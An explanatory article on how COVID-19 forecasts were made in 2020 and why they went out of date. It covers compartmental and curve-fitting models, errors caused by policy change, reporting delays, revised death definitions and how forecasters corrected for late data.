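# Keeping COVID-19 forecasts current in 2020: why single-team forecasts went stale and how teams tried to update them

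## How COVID-19 forecasts were made in 2020

COVID-19 is an infectious disease that appeared in Wuhan, China, in December 2019. The World Health Organization described it as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and by the end of September countries had reported more than 33 million confirmed infections and more than a million deaths. Throughout 2020, researchers published forecasts of how many people in a given place would test positive, need a hospital bed or die over the coming days, weeks or months. Hospitals and governments wanted these forecasts because they had to arrange beds, staff and ventilators before patients arrived. The data behind the forecasts and people's behaviour changed daily, so keeping a forecast current took separate work after it was made.

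### What a forecast contains

*A critical evaluation of COVID-19 pandemic forecasts* (Reich, 2020) described short-term forecasting as making "falsifiable, evaluable predictions of observable future quantities." To check a forecast, people need to know its target (the quantity predicted, such as deaths per week), its place, and its forecast date (the day the team made it). A forecast can use only the data available by that date. Its horizon is how far past that date it reaches, usually measured in weeks. A prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 95%.

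*Real-time forecasts of the 2019-nCoV epidemic in China* (Roosa, Lee and colleagues, 2020) is an early example. It forecast the total number of confirmed cases in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan, 5, 10 and 15 days after 9 February 2020, when the province had reported 27,100 cases. The three models' average forecasts for 24 February, the last of those dates, ranged from 37,415 to 38,028 cases.

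That narrow range is only the gap between the three models' central estimates. To get prediction intervals, the team generated 200 artificial versions of the case data with random variation added, refitted each model to every version, and ran 30 simulations forward from each fit. The resulting 6,000 curves gave a 95% interval for each future day. These intervals cover chance variation in the counts and uncertainty in the fitted parameters, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that officials change how they count cases.

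Forecasters in 2020 had no common standard for what to report. Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021) later published one in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. Their 19-item checklist, EPIFORGE, includes defining the target, justifying the horizon and explaining the uncertainty. The panel was due to settle the last items at a meeting in January 2020, but the checklist did not come out until October 2021.

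### Nowcasts and scenario projections

A nowcast is an estimate of the present state of the epidemic, corrected for reports that have not yet arrived. Reich illustrated the need for nowcasts with influenza data from New England. The figures available on 29 December 2017 showed flu activity falling. A model that treated them as accurate predicted a further decline, while one that allowed for errors in them predicted growth. Later revisions to the data showed that activity had been rising. For COVID-19, *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay* treated recent infections in Germany as a table with an empty cell for each report still to come, and used the usual pattern of delays to fill in the cells.

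A scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held. *The challenges of modeling and forecasting the spread of COVID-19* (Bertozzi, Franco and colleagues, 2020) presented two for California. In one, the virus kept spreading at its early rate. In the other, distancing halved that rate from 27 March to 5 May and then stopped abruptly. Distancing delayed the peak but only slightly reduced total cases over the epidemic. The team called the sudden stop "extreme and hypothetical" and warned readers not to expect accurate percentages.

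In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) call forecasts unconditional predictions and scenario projections conditional ones. They say that forecasts also rest on assumptions, but that forecasters include any doubt about those assumptions in the forecast's uncertainty, while scenario designers fix the assumptions and usually give no probability that they will hold. By that test, many 2020 forecasts were close to scenario projections. For example, Roosa and colleagues assumed that China's containment measures would continue, and their intervals did not account for the chance that they would not.

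People also used the terms inconsistently. At a workshop summarised in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London stressed that people often call all these products "forecasts", while he reserved "projection" for an extrapolation that assumes present conditions stay constant. The confusion matters when judging the results. Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025) point out in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* that analysts can compare forecasts and nowcasts with what later happened, but can rarely do so with a scenario projection because its assumptions are unlikely ever to come fully true.

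### The reproduction number and the generation interval

Almost every account of how fast the virus was spreading uses two quantities, R and R0. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects at a given time. The epidemic grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. R falls when people keep apart and when fewer people remain susceptible. R0 is its value at the start, when nobody is immune. Bertozzi and colleagues cite estimates of R0 between 1.5 and 6 for the period before social distancing.

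The generation interval is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. It varies from case to case, so modellers describe it with a probability for each number of days. Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend a method for near real-time use that ties the two quantities together:

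R on day t = I(t) ÷ [w(1) × I(t − 1) + w(2) × I(t − 2) + …]

Here I(t) is the number of new infections on day t, and w(s) is the probability that s days separate an infection from the one it causes. If every generation interval lasted exactly five days, R would equal today's infections divided by those of five days ago, so 200 infections today and 100 five days ago would give an R of 2.

An error in the generation interval therefore becomes an error in R, and the interval is hard to measure because nobody sees the moment of infection. *Estimating the generation interval for coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* used pairs of patients in which one had infected the other, and found a mean of 5.2 days in Singapore (uncertainty range 3.78 to 6.78) and 3.95 days in Tianjin, China (3.01 to 4.91). The ranges overlap, but with R at 2 and every interval equal to the mean, daily infections would multiply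 about 42-fold in four weeks using the Singapore mean and about 136-fold using the Tianjin mean.

### Three kinds of model

Most early COVID-19 forecasts came from compartmental models, which divide a population into groups and move people between them. The common version in 2020 was the SEIR model. Its groups are the susceptible (S), the exposed, who have caught the virus but cannot yet pass it on (E), the infected, who can (I), and the recovered, written here as Rec to keep the letter R for the reproduction number. In a population of N people, four equations give the daily change in each group:

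- dS/dt = −βSI/N. Susceptible people catch the virus at a rate that depends on how many infectious people they meet.
- dE/dt = βSI/N − aE. The newly infected enter the exposed group and leave it at rate a, where 1/a is the average incubation time.
- dI/dt = aE − γI. They become infectious, and stop being infectious at rate γ.
- dRec/dt = γI. The recovered group collects everyone who has finished. Bertozzi and colleagues count deaths as a part of it.

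In this model R0 equals β/γ. Bertozzi and colleagues fitted the simpler SIR version, which has no exposed group, to New York deaths up to the end of March 2020. They got an R0 of 4.1 and a γ of 0.1, which means an average infectious period of ten days and a β of 0.41 per day.

The modeller starts with the population size and a series of reported cases or deaths, and has to estimate β, γ, a and the number of people infected at the start. A model fitted to deaths also needs the share of infections that kill, which Bertozzi and colleagues set at 1%. These estimates are unreliable early in an epidemic. Reducing the starting share of infected people from one in ten thousand to one in a million delays the peak without changing the shape of the epidemic curve, and a few weeks of small, noisy counts are hardly enough to distinguish the two cases. A wrong guess about the share of infections that kill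 shifts the peak in the same way. The choice of data also affected which model fitted best. For California and Indiana, it was the SEIR model for confirmed cases and the SIR model for deaths.

*The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* questions whether these models were suited to forecasting at all. It says that the researchers who introduced the SIR approach applied it to an epidemic that had already ended, and that its later use for real-time prediction partly explains its failures. Modellers can account for public health measures by lowering β when a lockdown begins, as the California scenarios show, so the paper's criticism that the models ignore these measures is too broad. But modellers have to decide how much to lower β, and for the weeks ahead they have to guess what governments and the public will do.

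Curve fitting projects future deaths from those already reported, without modelling transmission. The modeller assumes that cumulative deaths in each place will follow an S-shaped curve and uses the daily death counts to estimate its final level, the date of its steepest rise and its steepness. Death counts have an advantage over case counts because they depend less on how many people get tested. The best-known example is *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), which the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington released on 26 March.

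The weakness was the assumed shape of the curve. *Awareness-driven Behavior Changes Can Shift the Shape of Epidemics Away from Peaks* objected that early versions of the IHME curve were symmetric. A peak two weeks away therefore implied a return to the current level in four weeks and a rapid decline after that. Johns Hopkins NCRC, a university project that reviewed new COVID-19 research, similarly wrote in its review of the IHME paper that the method could not easily represent a slow decline or a resurgence.

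Statistical extrapolation is the broadest of the three approaches, and curve fitting is arguably a special case of it. Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting of COVID-19 confirmed cases*, liken it to spotting a pattern in a sequence of numbers and guessing the next one. One of the models that Roosa and colleagues used for Hubei, the generalized logistic growth model, shows how little it needs:

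dC/dt = r × C^p × (1 − C/K)

C is the cumulative number of reported cases. The modeller estimates the growth rate r, the final size K, and an exponent p that equals 1 for exponential growth and is smaller for slower growth. The team's last fit used only 19 daily totals. It gave a p of 0.99 for Hubei, close to exponential, and 0.67 for the rest of China. The method did not require the incubation time or the number of unreported infections, which was an advantage in February 2020. However, users cannot change anything in such a model to estimate the effect of closing schools.

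Many teams mixed the approaches. Youyang Gu, an independent forecaster, used machine learning to tune a standard compartmental model.

### Who made forecasts and who used them

University groups produced many of the forecasts. Reich's list of teams active by the summer of 2020 also includes Los Alamos National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Army Corps of Engineers, a company called Auquan, and Gu, who worked alone. By November more than 50 groups were sending predictions to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a shared repository that opened in April. The total number of models was far larger. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* screened 386.

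Studies of Iran's epidemic illustrate where teams published their estimates. *Rapid review of COVID-19 epidemic estimation studies for Iran* (Pourmalek, Rezaei Hemami and colleagues, 2021) found 131 studies and kept 29 that met minimum reporting standards. Eighteen were journal articles, two were preprints (papers posted online before peer review), two were unreviewed reports and seven were websites. Six of the websites came from international teams that updated their estimates periodically. Three of those teams, including Los Alamos and Gu, had published no paper, so their websites were the only account of their methods.

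Predictions of cumulative deaths in Iran by 19 April 2020 ranged from 1,777 to 388,951. Some of that gap probably comes from mixing forecasts with scenario projections, since the 29 studies contained 84 combinations of model and scenario, some of which assumed no public health measures. But a health official looking for one number would have had trouble telling the forecasts from the scenario projections, and Pourmalek and colleagues found no study that stated all its assumptions.

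Governments used the models anyway. In Britain, a standing group of university modellers, SPI-M-O, reported to the scientific committee that advised ministers. On 16 March, Imperial College London published scenario projections of what would happen if Britain and the United States failed to act quickly, and both governments responded with stricter distancing rules. Other countries had looser arrangements. *How does policy modelling work in practice?* (Hadley, Rich and colleagues, 2025) compared several countries and found that many of the networks linking scientists to policymakers had been put together ad hoc.

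In the United States, Becker's Hospital Review's *Updated COVID-19 peak dates, state by state* attributed the wide use of the IHME forecasts to a lack of national models from federal agencies. In Hawaii, for example, state policymakers with few or no epidemiologists to advise them turned to the IHME website while deciding whether to convert hotel rooms or a convention centre into hospital space, according to *Mitigation Planning and Policies Informed by COVID-19 Modeling*. Hawaii had fewer than five deaths at the time, so the forecast of its hospital demand used the ratio of hospitalizations to deaths from seven harder-hit places.

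Some hospitals made their own forecasts. In *Locally Informed Modeling to Predict Hospital and Intensive Care Unit Capacity*, staff started a simple SIR model with ten infected people and matched it to four days of their own intensive-care counts to produce a two-week forecast from 16 March. A week later, they made another to account for new social restrictions.

### Two complaints

That hospital could redo its forecast within a week because the people who needed it also ran the model. Most users of forecasts relied on models run by others, and they had two main complaints.

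A published forecast did not change after its date. Larsen and Kraay (2024), in *Transparent transmission models for informing public health policy*, write that the science behind pandemic policy moved so fast that a finding could be obsolete before it appeared in print. When Johns Hopkins NCRC reviewed the IHME paper, newer runs of the same model already projected lower demand for hospital care than the paper did. IHME's own page for the paper now directs readers to a separate site for current projections.

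The other complaint was that, in practice, only the people who made a forecast could update it. New data alone were often not enough. The model in *On COVID-19 Modelling* (2020) took in the latest case counts automatically, but the paper noted that the model would need changes whenever better information about undetected infections appeared. Outsiders could seldom make such changes, or even adapt a forecast to their own area. *A Bayesian susceptible-infectious-hospitalized-ventilated-recovered model to predict demand for COVID-19 inpatient care* complained that users could not customise the IHME model or most other well-known models locally, and IHME offered no forecasts for areas smaller than a state. If a forecast's makers stopped work, the updates stopped too, as happened with one of the seven websites in the Iranian review.

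## Why a forecast goes out of date

A forecast that nobody updates goes wrong for several reasons, some faster than others. A small error in the growth rate changes the forecast little in the first week but a lot by the eighth. A new lockdown can make a forecast wrong within days. Some forecasts were already old when journals published them.

### Small errors in growth compound

If every generation interval lasts exactly g days and R stays constant, the virus goes through t/g rounds of infection in t days. Each round multiplies new infections by R, so daily infections change by a factor of R^(t/g). If g is five days, four weeks contain 5.6 rounds. The table shows the resulting factor for four values of R.

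| Horizon | R = 0.9 | R = 1.1 | R = 1.2 | R = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| 2 weeks | 0.74 | 1.31 | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| 4 weeks | 0.55 | 1.71 | 2.78 | 4.35 |
| 8 weeks | 0.31 | 2.91 | 7.71 | 18.9 |

Suppose a team estimates R at 1.1 when the true value is 1.2. After one week, infections are 13% above its forecast, and the team may not have noticed the error. Infections are 1.6 times the forecast after four weeks and more than two and a half times the forecast after eight.

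A change of policy causes a much larger error. If R is 1.3 on the forecast date, the team will expect daily infections to multiply by 4.35 in four weeks. If the government closes bars and schools the next day and R falls to 0.9, daily infections will instead drop to 0.55 times their starting level, and the forecast will be about eight times too high.

In spring 2020 teams could not count on knowing R to within 0.1. Childs, Kain and colleagues built an SEIR model of Santa Clara County, California, in March 2020. In *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19* (2021), they refitted it to the deaths known at weekly intervals from 1 April to 24 June. With data up to 15 April, the model put R confidently below 1. With one more week of data, the estimates ran from 0.76 to 1.34, which by the formula above is about a 24-fold difference over four weeks. The extra week had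 brought more deaths, most of them in long-term care facilities, but the model treated the county as one evenly mixed population, with no separate group for care homes.

Real epidemics seldom follow the formula for eight weeks, because people and governments react when deaths rise. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* gives this as the likely reason many transmission models predicted too many deaths. These reactions can make case growth closer to a straight line. Economists routinely model such reactions, but most COVID-19 transmission models did not include them.

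### How fast real forecasts lost accuracy

The same paper measured how much accuracy forecasts lost in practice. Of the 386 models its team screened, only seven predicted deaths in at least five countries at least four weeks ahead and offered downloadable results with dated copies of past forecasts. They came from IHME, Imperial College London, Los Alamos, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Southern California (USC), the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and Youyang Gu.

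The team measured each forecast's error as the absolute difference between predicted and reported cumulative deaths, as a percentage of reported deaths, and then took the median of these errors. For models released in October 2020, the median error was 1.0% at one week and 26.9% at twelve weeks. At six weeks, it was between 7% and 13%, depending on the model. The paper calls this "surprisingly good performance."

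Those percentages make the forecasts look more accurate than they were, especially at short horizons, because most of the deaths in a cumulative total have already occurred by the forecast date. Suppose a country has had 10,000 deaths, and a team forecasts 100 more each week when 200 a week occur. The forecast for each week is wrong by half, but the error in the cumulative total is only 1.0% after one week and 9.7% after twelve. So part of the reported rise from 1.0% to 26.9% comes from the choice of measure. The paper also shifted every forecast to match the reported deaths on its release date, which removed any error in the starting point. Errors in weekly deaths, reported in its supplement, grew with the horizon too.

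Members of IHME's own forecasting team wrote the comparison, and IHME's model ranked second at twelve weeks, with an error of 24.6% against 23.7% for USC's. They published their data and code, so others could check the ranking. The selection of models is probably a larger limitation, because seven teams that covered many countries and kept dated archives are unlikely to represent the other 379 models.

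The models look worse when judged on the timing of the peak in daily deaths, a measure that avoids the problem with cumulative totals. Their median error in predicting the date of a peak was 8 days for forecasts made one week ahead, 20 days at six weeks ahead and 29 days at eight weeks ahead. They tended to place the peak about a week too early, and they did only slightly better on later peaks than on first ones (16 days against 19).

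### Policy and behaviour change

Future policy is hard to guess. In *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023) checked how much their own guesses had affected the accuracy of their projections. Between June and August 2020, they had used Covasim, a model that simulates individual people and their contacts at home, school and work, to project infections and diagnosed cases in 72 places across ten countries from 15 September to 31 October. The projections helped to choose trial sites for the Janssen vaccine, since a trial needs places where many people are catching the virus.

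The team ran five scenarios for each place. One kept the existing rules, and the other four raised transmission by 10% or 20%, starting six or ten weeks after the last available data. Where cases were already climbing again without a lockdown, the team modelled tighter rules instead. The projected range ran from the lowest to the highest of the five median results.

Diagnosed cases fell inside the projected range in 27 places and outside it in 45. The projection was too low in 78% of the misses. For Paris, the team projected that between 0.41% and 0.52% of the population would test positive in 30 days, but the actual figure was 3.70%. Some of the successes were of little use because the range was so wide. New York counted as a success with a range of 741 to 416,358 new infections.

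The team then tested 17 variables as possible explanations, including poverty, temperature and population density. After adjustment, the only statistically significant one was whether restrictions had changed in the direction the team assumed, within a month of the assumed date. The odds of a correct projection were about 15 times as high when the policy assumption was right, but the size of the effect is very uncertain (95% interval 2.20 to 208.70). In the raw counts, 25 of 51 projections were correct when the assumption was right, compared with 2 of 21 when it was wrong.

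Houdroge and colleagues note that the poor score after a wrong policy guess is unsurprising, because a projection for a scenario that never happened is not really inaccurate. More troubling, half the projections failed even when the policy guess was right. The team could only estimate the effect of a future restriction from the effect of past ones, and people may not respond to a second lockdown as they did to the first. The model also assumed a constant number of daily tests, and that number was off by more than 25% in 58 of the 72 places. This matters because the number of diagnosed cases depends partly on how many tests are done.

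Oddly, the projections with older data did better. The median gap between the last data and 15 September was 70 days for the correct projections and 43 for the others. The timing of the scenarios probably explains this. New York's data ended on 7 July, so the modelled changes began on 18 August or 15 September and the scenarios had weeks to diverge. Paris's data ended on 24 August, so on the same timetable its changes would have begun on 5 October or on 2 November, two days after the projection window closed. That left hardly any time for the scenarios to diverge, so the range was narrow.

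Weekly versions of the Santa Clara model show the same kind of failure. The model used a single number for how much the shelter-in-place order reduced transmission from 17 March onwards. This worked while people followed the order, and versions fitted between 22 April and 27 May predicted deaths fairly well. The county then relaxed its rules, and cases began to rise in late May. Deaths were still low, and the team had fitted the model only to deaths, so the June versions projected that the epidemic would fade out by the end of the month. Adding each week's new deaths did not correct this, because the model could not represent a later change in distancing.

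Governments and the public also react to forecasts, as they did to Imperial College's projections in March 2020. When that happens, comparing a forecast with later deaths cannot show whether the model was bad or people heeded the warning. Childs and colleagues estimated a median of 6,140 deaths in Santa Clara County if shelter-in-place ended on 1 June 2020 and no other measures replaced it, with a 95% range from 546 to 19,494. The county had recorded 2,201 deaths by July 2021, but it had kept some measures in place.

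A team can try to build governments' reactions into its forecast. IHME's main scenario in October 2020 assumed that governments would reimpose distancing rules for six weeks whenever daily deaths reached 8 per million. According to Pourmalek and colleagues, this scenario projected 67,186 deaths in Iran by the end of the year, compared with 70,877 if the government kept easing its rules. Such a forecast should be more accurate after a new lockdown than one that assumes no change, but it still depends on governments acting at the assumed threshold.

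### Assumptions from earlier outbreaks

Teams working in March 2020 had little local data and took many of their numbers from elsewhere. Childs and colleagues used a few weeks of daily deaths to try to estimate the initial transmission rate, the effect of the shelter order and the number of people infected at the start, but they were never able to determine the last of these. For the model's other parameters, they tried ranges of plausible values or used published values, several of which came from outbreaks in China, Italy and Singapore.

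Some borrowed values, such as the incubation period, depend mostly on the virus and should hold elsewhere. The ratio of deaths to reported cases depends much more on the place and the month. In Santa Clara County, deaths stayed roughly flat through July and August 2020 while reported cases climbed above 300 a day. The team suggests several reasons: a larger share of infections may have been in people at low risk, care had improved, care homes were better protected, and wider testing found more mild cases. Anyone who applied the spring ratio to July's cases would have predicted far too many deaths.

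One of the Iranian studies searched the records of 367 Chinese cities for the growth curves most like Iran's and used them to project Iran's epidemic. It predicted that, if strict control measures continued, Iran would have the epidemic under control by the end of April and that it would end before June. Instead, Iran's reported daily cases reached a second peak on 4 June, and daily deaths reached new highs in late July and again in October. The Chinese curves included the effect of Chinese lockdowns, so the forecast depended on Iran's measures working equally well.

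A model can also fail by assuming that recent trends will continue. The forecasts in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* largely agreed about June to August 2020 but disagreed about the winter. Models that ignored seasonality tended to predict flat or falling deaths, while those that included it predicted large increases. Deaths did surge that winter across much of the Northern Hemisphere.

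The region where models did worst also changed. Models released in July had their largest six-week errors in sub-Saharan Africa (24.7%), while those released in October had theirs in Eastern Europe and Central Asia (29.8%). A good record in one region and season was therefore weak evidence that a model would do well in another.

### Publication takes months

Conditions kept changing while papers waited for publication. *Dynamic transmission modeling of COVID-19 to support decision-making in Brazil* (de Almeida, Simon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 81 modelling studies of Brazil's epidemic. For those that appeared in journals, the time from submission to publication ranged from 7 to 395 days, with a median of 98 and a mean of about 114. If a team submitted a four-week forecast on the day it was made, and the journal took the median time, the forecast period would have ended ten weeks before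 publication.

Some journals were much faster early in the pandemic. *Global academic response to COVID‐19* found that early COVID-19 papers took a median of 5 days from submission to acceptance and 5 more to publication. Papers on MERS, another coronavirus disease, had taken 71.5 days to be accepted. But the COVID-19 sample included case reports and other clinical studies as well as epidemiology, and journals later slowed down.

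Drzymalla, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19-Related manuscripts*, followed COVID-19 preprints in all fields. They cite an earlier analysis which found that preprints posted on the server medRxiv in the first half of 2020 took a median of 46 days to reach a journal. Their own estimate, covering eight servers across 2020 and 2021, was 178 days. Only 29% of the epidemiology preprints on medRxiv and its sister server bioRxiv had reached a journal by January 2022.

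Preprints let readers see a forecast without that wait, and authors can post newer versions, but 71% of COVID-19 preprints on medRxiv and bioRxiv had only one version. Even a short delay before posting could matter. Childs and colleagues finished their first analyses on 13 April 2020 and posted the preprint on 30 April. The week of deaths that moved their estimate of R from clearly below 1 to a range that included 1 fell within those 17 days.

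Journal papers usually presented forecasts made on a single date. In *An evaluation of prospective COVID-19 modelling studies in the USA*, Nixon, Jindal and colleagues (2022) examined 136 papers, most of them from highly cited journals. Of the 63 that made predictions up to four weeks ahead, 39 showed predictions from only one date. Among the 14 short-term papers by teams that contributed to the US Forecast Hub, only one was limited to a single date. Readers can't tell from a single date's predictions whether the model would have stayed accurate when the epidemic changed direction.

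### The Iranian forecasts

The studies of Iran show that it can be hard to tell a stale forecast from one that was wrong for other reasons. The official count of deaths by 19 April 2020 was 5,118, nearly three times the low end of the predicted range (1,777) and just over 1% of the high end (388,951).

Neither extreme is much evidence of how forecasts go out of date. The lowest figure is the bottom of a 95% range in an Imperial College release from October 2020, which estimated past deaths along with future ones, so it was not made in advance. The highest came from an approximate calculation in a study whose SIR model gave 39,026 for the same day. A preprint that simply extended the recent trend, with predictions running from 21 March, gave 5,378 deaths for 18 April, four weeks ahead (range 3,929 to 7,003). That was within about 5% of the next day's official count.

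The official count was itself too low. In October 2020 a deputy health minister said true deaths were on average about twice the reported number, because the reports included only people with a positive laboratory test. Another deputy minister put the factor at 2.5, and a member of the country's medical council put it at three to four. Doubling the count for 19 April gives about 10,200 deaths, and quadrupling it gives about 20,500.

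Allowing for unreported deaths changes which forecasts look accurate. The preprint that came within 5% predicted reported deaths, and it may have missed half or more of the actual deaths. Another study tried to allow for unreported deaths and predicted 41,702 to 44,078, eight times the official count but only about twice the higher corrected figure. Six of the 29 studies made some allowance for under-reporting or delays. No plausible correction would raise the official count to the forecast of 388,951. That would require a factor of 76, and the largest factor for deaths that Pourmalek and colleagues consider is 42.

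Forecasts also went out of date when new information changed the estimated start of the epidemic. Nine of the studies dated the epidemic from 19 February 2020, when Iran reported its first two cases. On 27 March the health ministry announced that the virus had probably arrived earlier, some time after 21 January. Any model that started on 19 February fitted the same number of deaths to fewer weeks of spread, which would tend to overestimate growth.

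### Signs that a forecast has expired

People who cannot rerun a model can still check a few things before they use its forecast.

- The forecast date and the horizon. If the page or paper gives no forecast date, the reader cannot tell which data the team had. A release can also mix estimates of the past with predictions, as Imperial College's did for Iran.
- The policy assumption. If the government has moved in the opposite direction, or more than a month away from the assumed date, the results from Houdroge and colleagues suggest that the projection is very unlikely to hold.
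- The prediction interval. One outcome in twenty should fall outside a 95% interval by chance, but several in a row on the same side are a reason to stop using the forecast. The newest counts may still be incomplete, so it is safer to judge by slightly older ones. Many papers do not allow this check, since half of those that Nixon and colleagues examined gave no numerical measure of uncertainty for their predictions.
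- Earlier indicators. Deaths follow infections by weeks. In the Santa Clara model, the average time from first symptoms to death was about 23.5 days, so a forecast of falling deaths could look accurate for most of a month after cases had started to rise.
- The source data. Iran stopped publishing cases and deaths by province on 23 March 2020, and after that nobody could update a provincial forecast from official figures.

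Childs and colleagues recommend that modellers routinely score their recent short-term forecasts and watch for parameter estimates that fluctuate or become imprecise. Their own model showed both warning signs. By 3 June it could no longer reproduce the rise in cases that had already occurred. By 24 June, the quality of its fit changed erratically as the team tried a series of values for the effect of the shelter order.

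## Correcting for late and revised data

A forecast starts from the most recent figures, which in an epidemic are usually the least complete. A team that refits its model every day to the latest counts may therefore predict a decline that is not happening. Older figures can change too, because health agencies add missed cases in batches and sometimes change what they count.

### Why the newest figures are too low

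An infected person enters the case count only after they fall ill and get tested, and a health agency reports the result. Abbott, Hellewell and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the time-varying reproduction number of SARS-CoV-2*, put the average time from infection to symptoms at 5.2 days and from symptoms to a case report at 6.5 days, a total of almost 12 days. Death reports came an average of 13.1 days after symptoms, or about 18 days after infection.

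The delays also varied widely. The time from symptoms to a case report had a standard deviation of 17 days. On the type of curve the team fitted, this means that half of all reports arrived within a little over two days of symptoms and a few took many weeks. These figures came from patients in more than 100 countries. Other teams used different delays, such as the much longer time from symptoms to death in the Santa Clara model.

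Death certificates were slower still. Public Health England (PHE), the national public health agency that UKHSA later replaced, explained its death counts in *Behind the headlines* (UKHSA, 2020) on 12 August 2020. The newest figures from death certificates then covered the week ending 31 July. PHE's faster daily count combined hospital notifications, reports from local outbreak teams, a search of health service records and death registrations.

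Agencies also have to choose which date to assign to each case. Brockhaus, Wolffram and colleagues (2023), in *Why are different estimates of the effective reproductive number so different?*, compared several sources of case data for Germany. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, dated cases by the day a local health authority registered them, usually the day of the positive test, and typically kept revising the latest three to five days. The World Health Organization (WHO) and Johns Hopkins University dated cases by the day they first appeared in the dataset. Their figures rarely changed afterwards but could still have cases on the wrong days. The WHO series ran somewhat later, and the Johns Hopkins series had occasional spikes.

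### A worked correction

Suppose 100 people die every day. The health agency reports 20% of deaths on the day they occur, 50% by the next day, 80% after two days and 100% after three. The counts for the latest four days are then 100, 80, 50 and 20, which looks like a collapse in deaths. Dividing each count by the share of deaths the agency has normally reported by that point recovers the true figure of 100.

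| Day of death | Reported so far | Share reported | Corrected deaths | 95% range of the corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days ago | 100 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Two days ago | 80 | 80% | 100 | 90 to 110 |
| Yesterday | 50 | 50% | 100 | 80 to 120 |
| Today | 20 | 20% | 100 | 60 to 140 |

The ranges assume that exactly 100 people die and that each death independently has the stated chance of being reported to the agency in time. Today's estimate is based on only 20 reports, so eight more or fewer would change it by 40 deaths.

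The ranges also assume that the shares are right. If today is a Sunday and the agency reports only 10% of deaths, the count will be 10 and the correction will give 50. The team will think that deaths have halved when they haven't changed.

Without correction, an estimate of R would be far too low. If the same delays affected a count of infections, and every generation interval lasted five days, the formula for R would divide today's count of 20 by the count of 100 from five days ago, giving 0.2 instead of the true value of 1.

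Some teams estimated the shares from the data, so the shares could change over time. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* uses a separate set of probabilities for each day that a person who falls ill that day will enter the records 0, 1, 2 or more days later. The researchers based this step on *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, a 2020 paper that estimated that R in Bavaria fell to about 1 on 20 March and 0.81 on 27 March (95% range 0.75 to 0.87). This approach needs the dates when each patient fell ill and entered the records, which many countries did not publish.

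### Backlogs and changed definitions

Dividing by the usual share does not help when an agency finds a batch of old cases. On 13 August 2020, computer problems stopped England from publishing its new cases. The next day, *Coronavirus cases in the UK* (Department of Health and Social Care and Public Health England, 2020) reported 1,441 new cases across the UK and added a net 1,058 older ones to the total. Calculating daily cases by subtracting each day's total from the next day's would have given too few on 13 August and a spike on 14 August.

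A change of definition can alter months of data at once. On 12 August 2020 the British government cut its official count of COVID-19 deaths from 46,706 to 41,329 (Associated Press, 2020). The change reached some forecasters' data on 17 August, when the total fell from 46,791 to 41,454. Subtracting the totals gives minus 5,337 deaths for that day, which no epidemic model can produce.

The government made the change because England had been counting everyone who died at any time after a positive test, whatever the cause. PHE chose this rule in April to avoid missing deaths. But as more people recovered, more of them later died of something else, and the count still included them. Under the new rule, a death counted only if it came within 28 days of a positive test. The UK government's *New UK-wide methodology agreed to record COVID-19 deaths* announced that daily death figures, which forecasters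 had been without for a while, would resume that day after the review.

The new definition reduced death counts for recent months by a much larger percentage than it reduced the total. Heneghan and Oke (2020), in *Public Health England has changed its definition of deaths*, reported that England's total fell by 13%, from 42,072 to 36,695. July's deaths fell by 72%, from 2,086 to 574, or from about 67 a day to about 19. A team that used July's old figures to forecast August would have started from a level more than three times as high as the one under the new definition.

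PHE reviewed deaths up to 3 August and found that the new 28-day limit excluded 4,219 of them, although 54% of those had COVID-19 on the death certificate. It therefore added a second measure, with a 60-day limit that did not apply to deaths with COVID-19 on the certificate. This measure reduced the old total by only 1,668. No method for correcting delays could have predicted these changes, so forecasters had to wait for PHE to recalculate the past figures before they could refit their models to them.

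### How epiforecasts.io estimated R

A group at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine tried to correct for delays in almost every country at once. It published estimates of R on epiforecasts.io from March 2020 to March 2022. The first version of the group's paper, published by Abbott and colleagues on 1 June 2020, describes the following steps.

1. Each day, a program collected the number of confirmed cases in each country from the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC). A country had to have reported at least 60 cases on a single day to qualify.
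2. The team estimated the delay from symptoms to report using 4,132 patients for whom both dates were public. To allow for uncertainty, they fitted curves to 100 random samples of these patients and drew 1,000 versions of the delay from the results.
3. For each reported case, the program drew a random delay and subtracted it from the report date to get a date of first symptoms. It did this 1,000 times.
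4. It then added people who had already fallen ill but were not yet in the reports, using the share of cases that agencies normally report within that many days.
5. It subtracted a second random delay, averaging five days, to get from symptoms to infection.
6. It calculated R from the resulting infections, with a generation interval averaging 3.6 days. It assumed that R had stayed constant over the previous one to seven days, and chose the length that best predicted the next day's cases.
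7. The site published the median estimate with a 90% range.

Step 4 applies the correction and includes its uncertainty. With 20 reports and an expected share of 20%, the team's formula adds an average of 84 people not yet reported, for a total of about 104, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 150. Because the team did not fully trust this step, they capped the correction at ten times the reported number and discarded the estimates for the last three days.

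The site also used R to report whether cases were rising or falling. It rated a decrease as definite if more than 95% of the simulated values of R were below 1, and as likely if more than 80% were. It used the label "unsure" when the share was between 20% and 80%, and rated an increase as likely or definite when the share was lower. On 23 May 2020 it rated a decrease as likely in England, Scotland and Wales, and used "unsure" for Northern Ireland.

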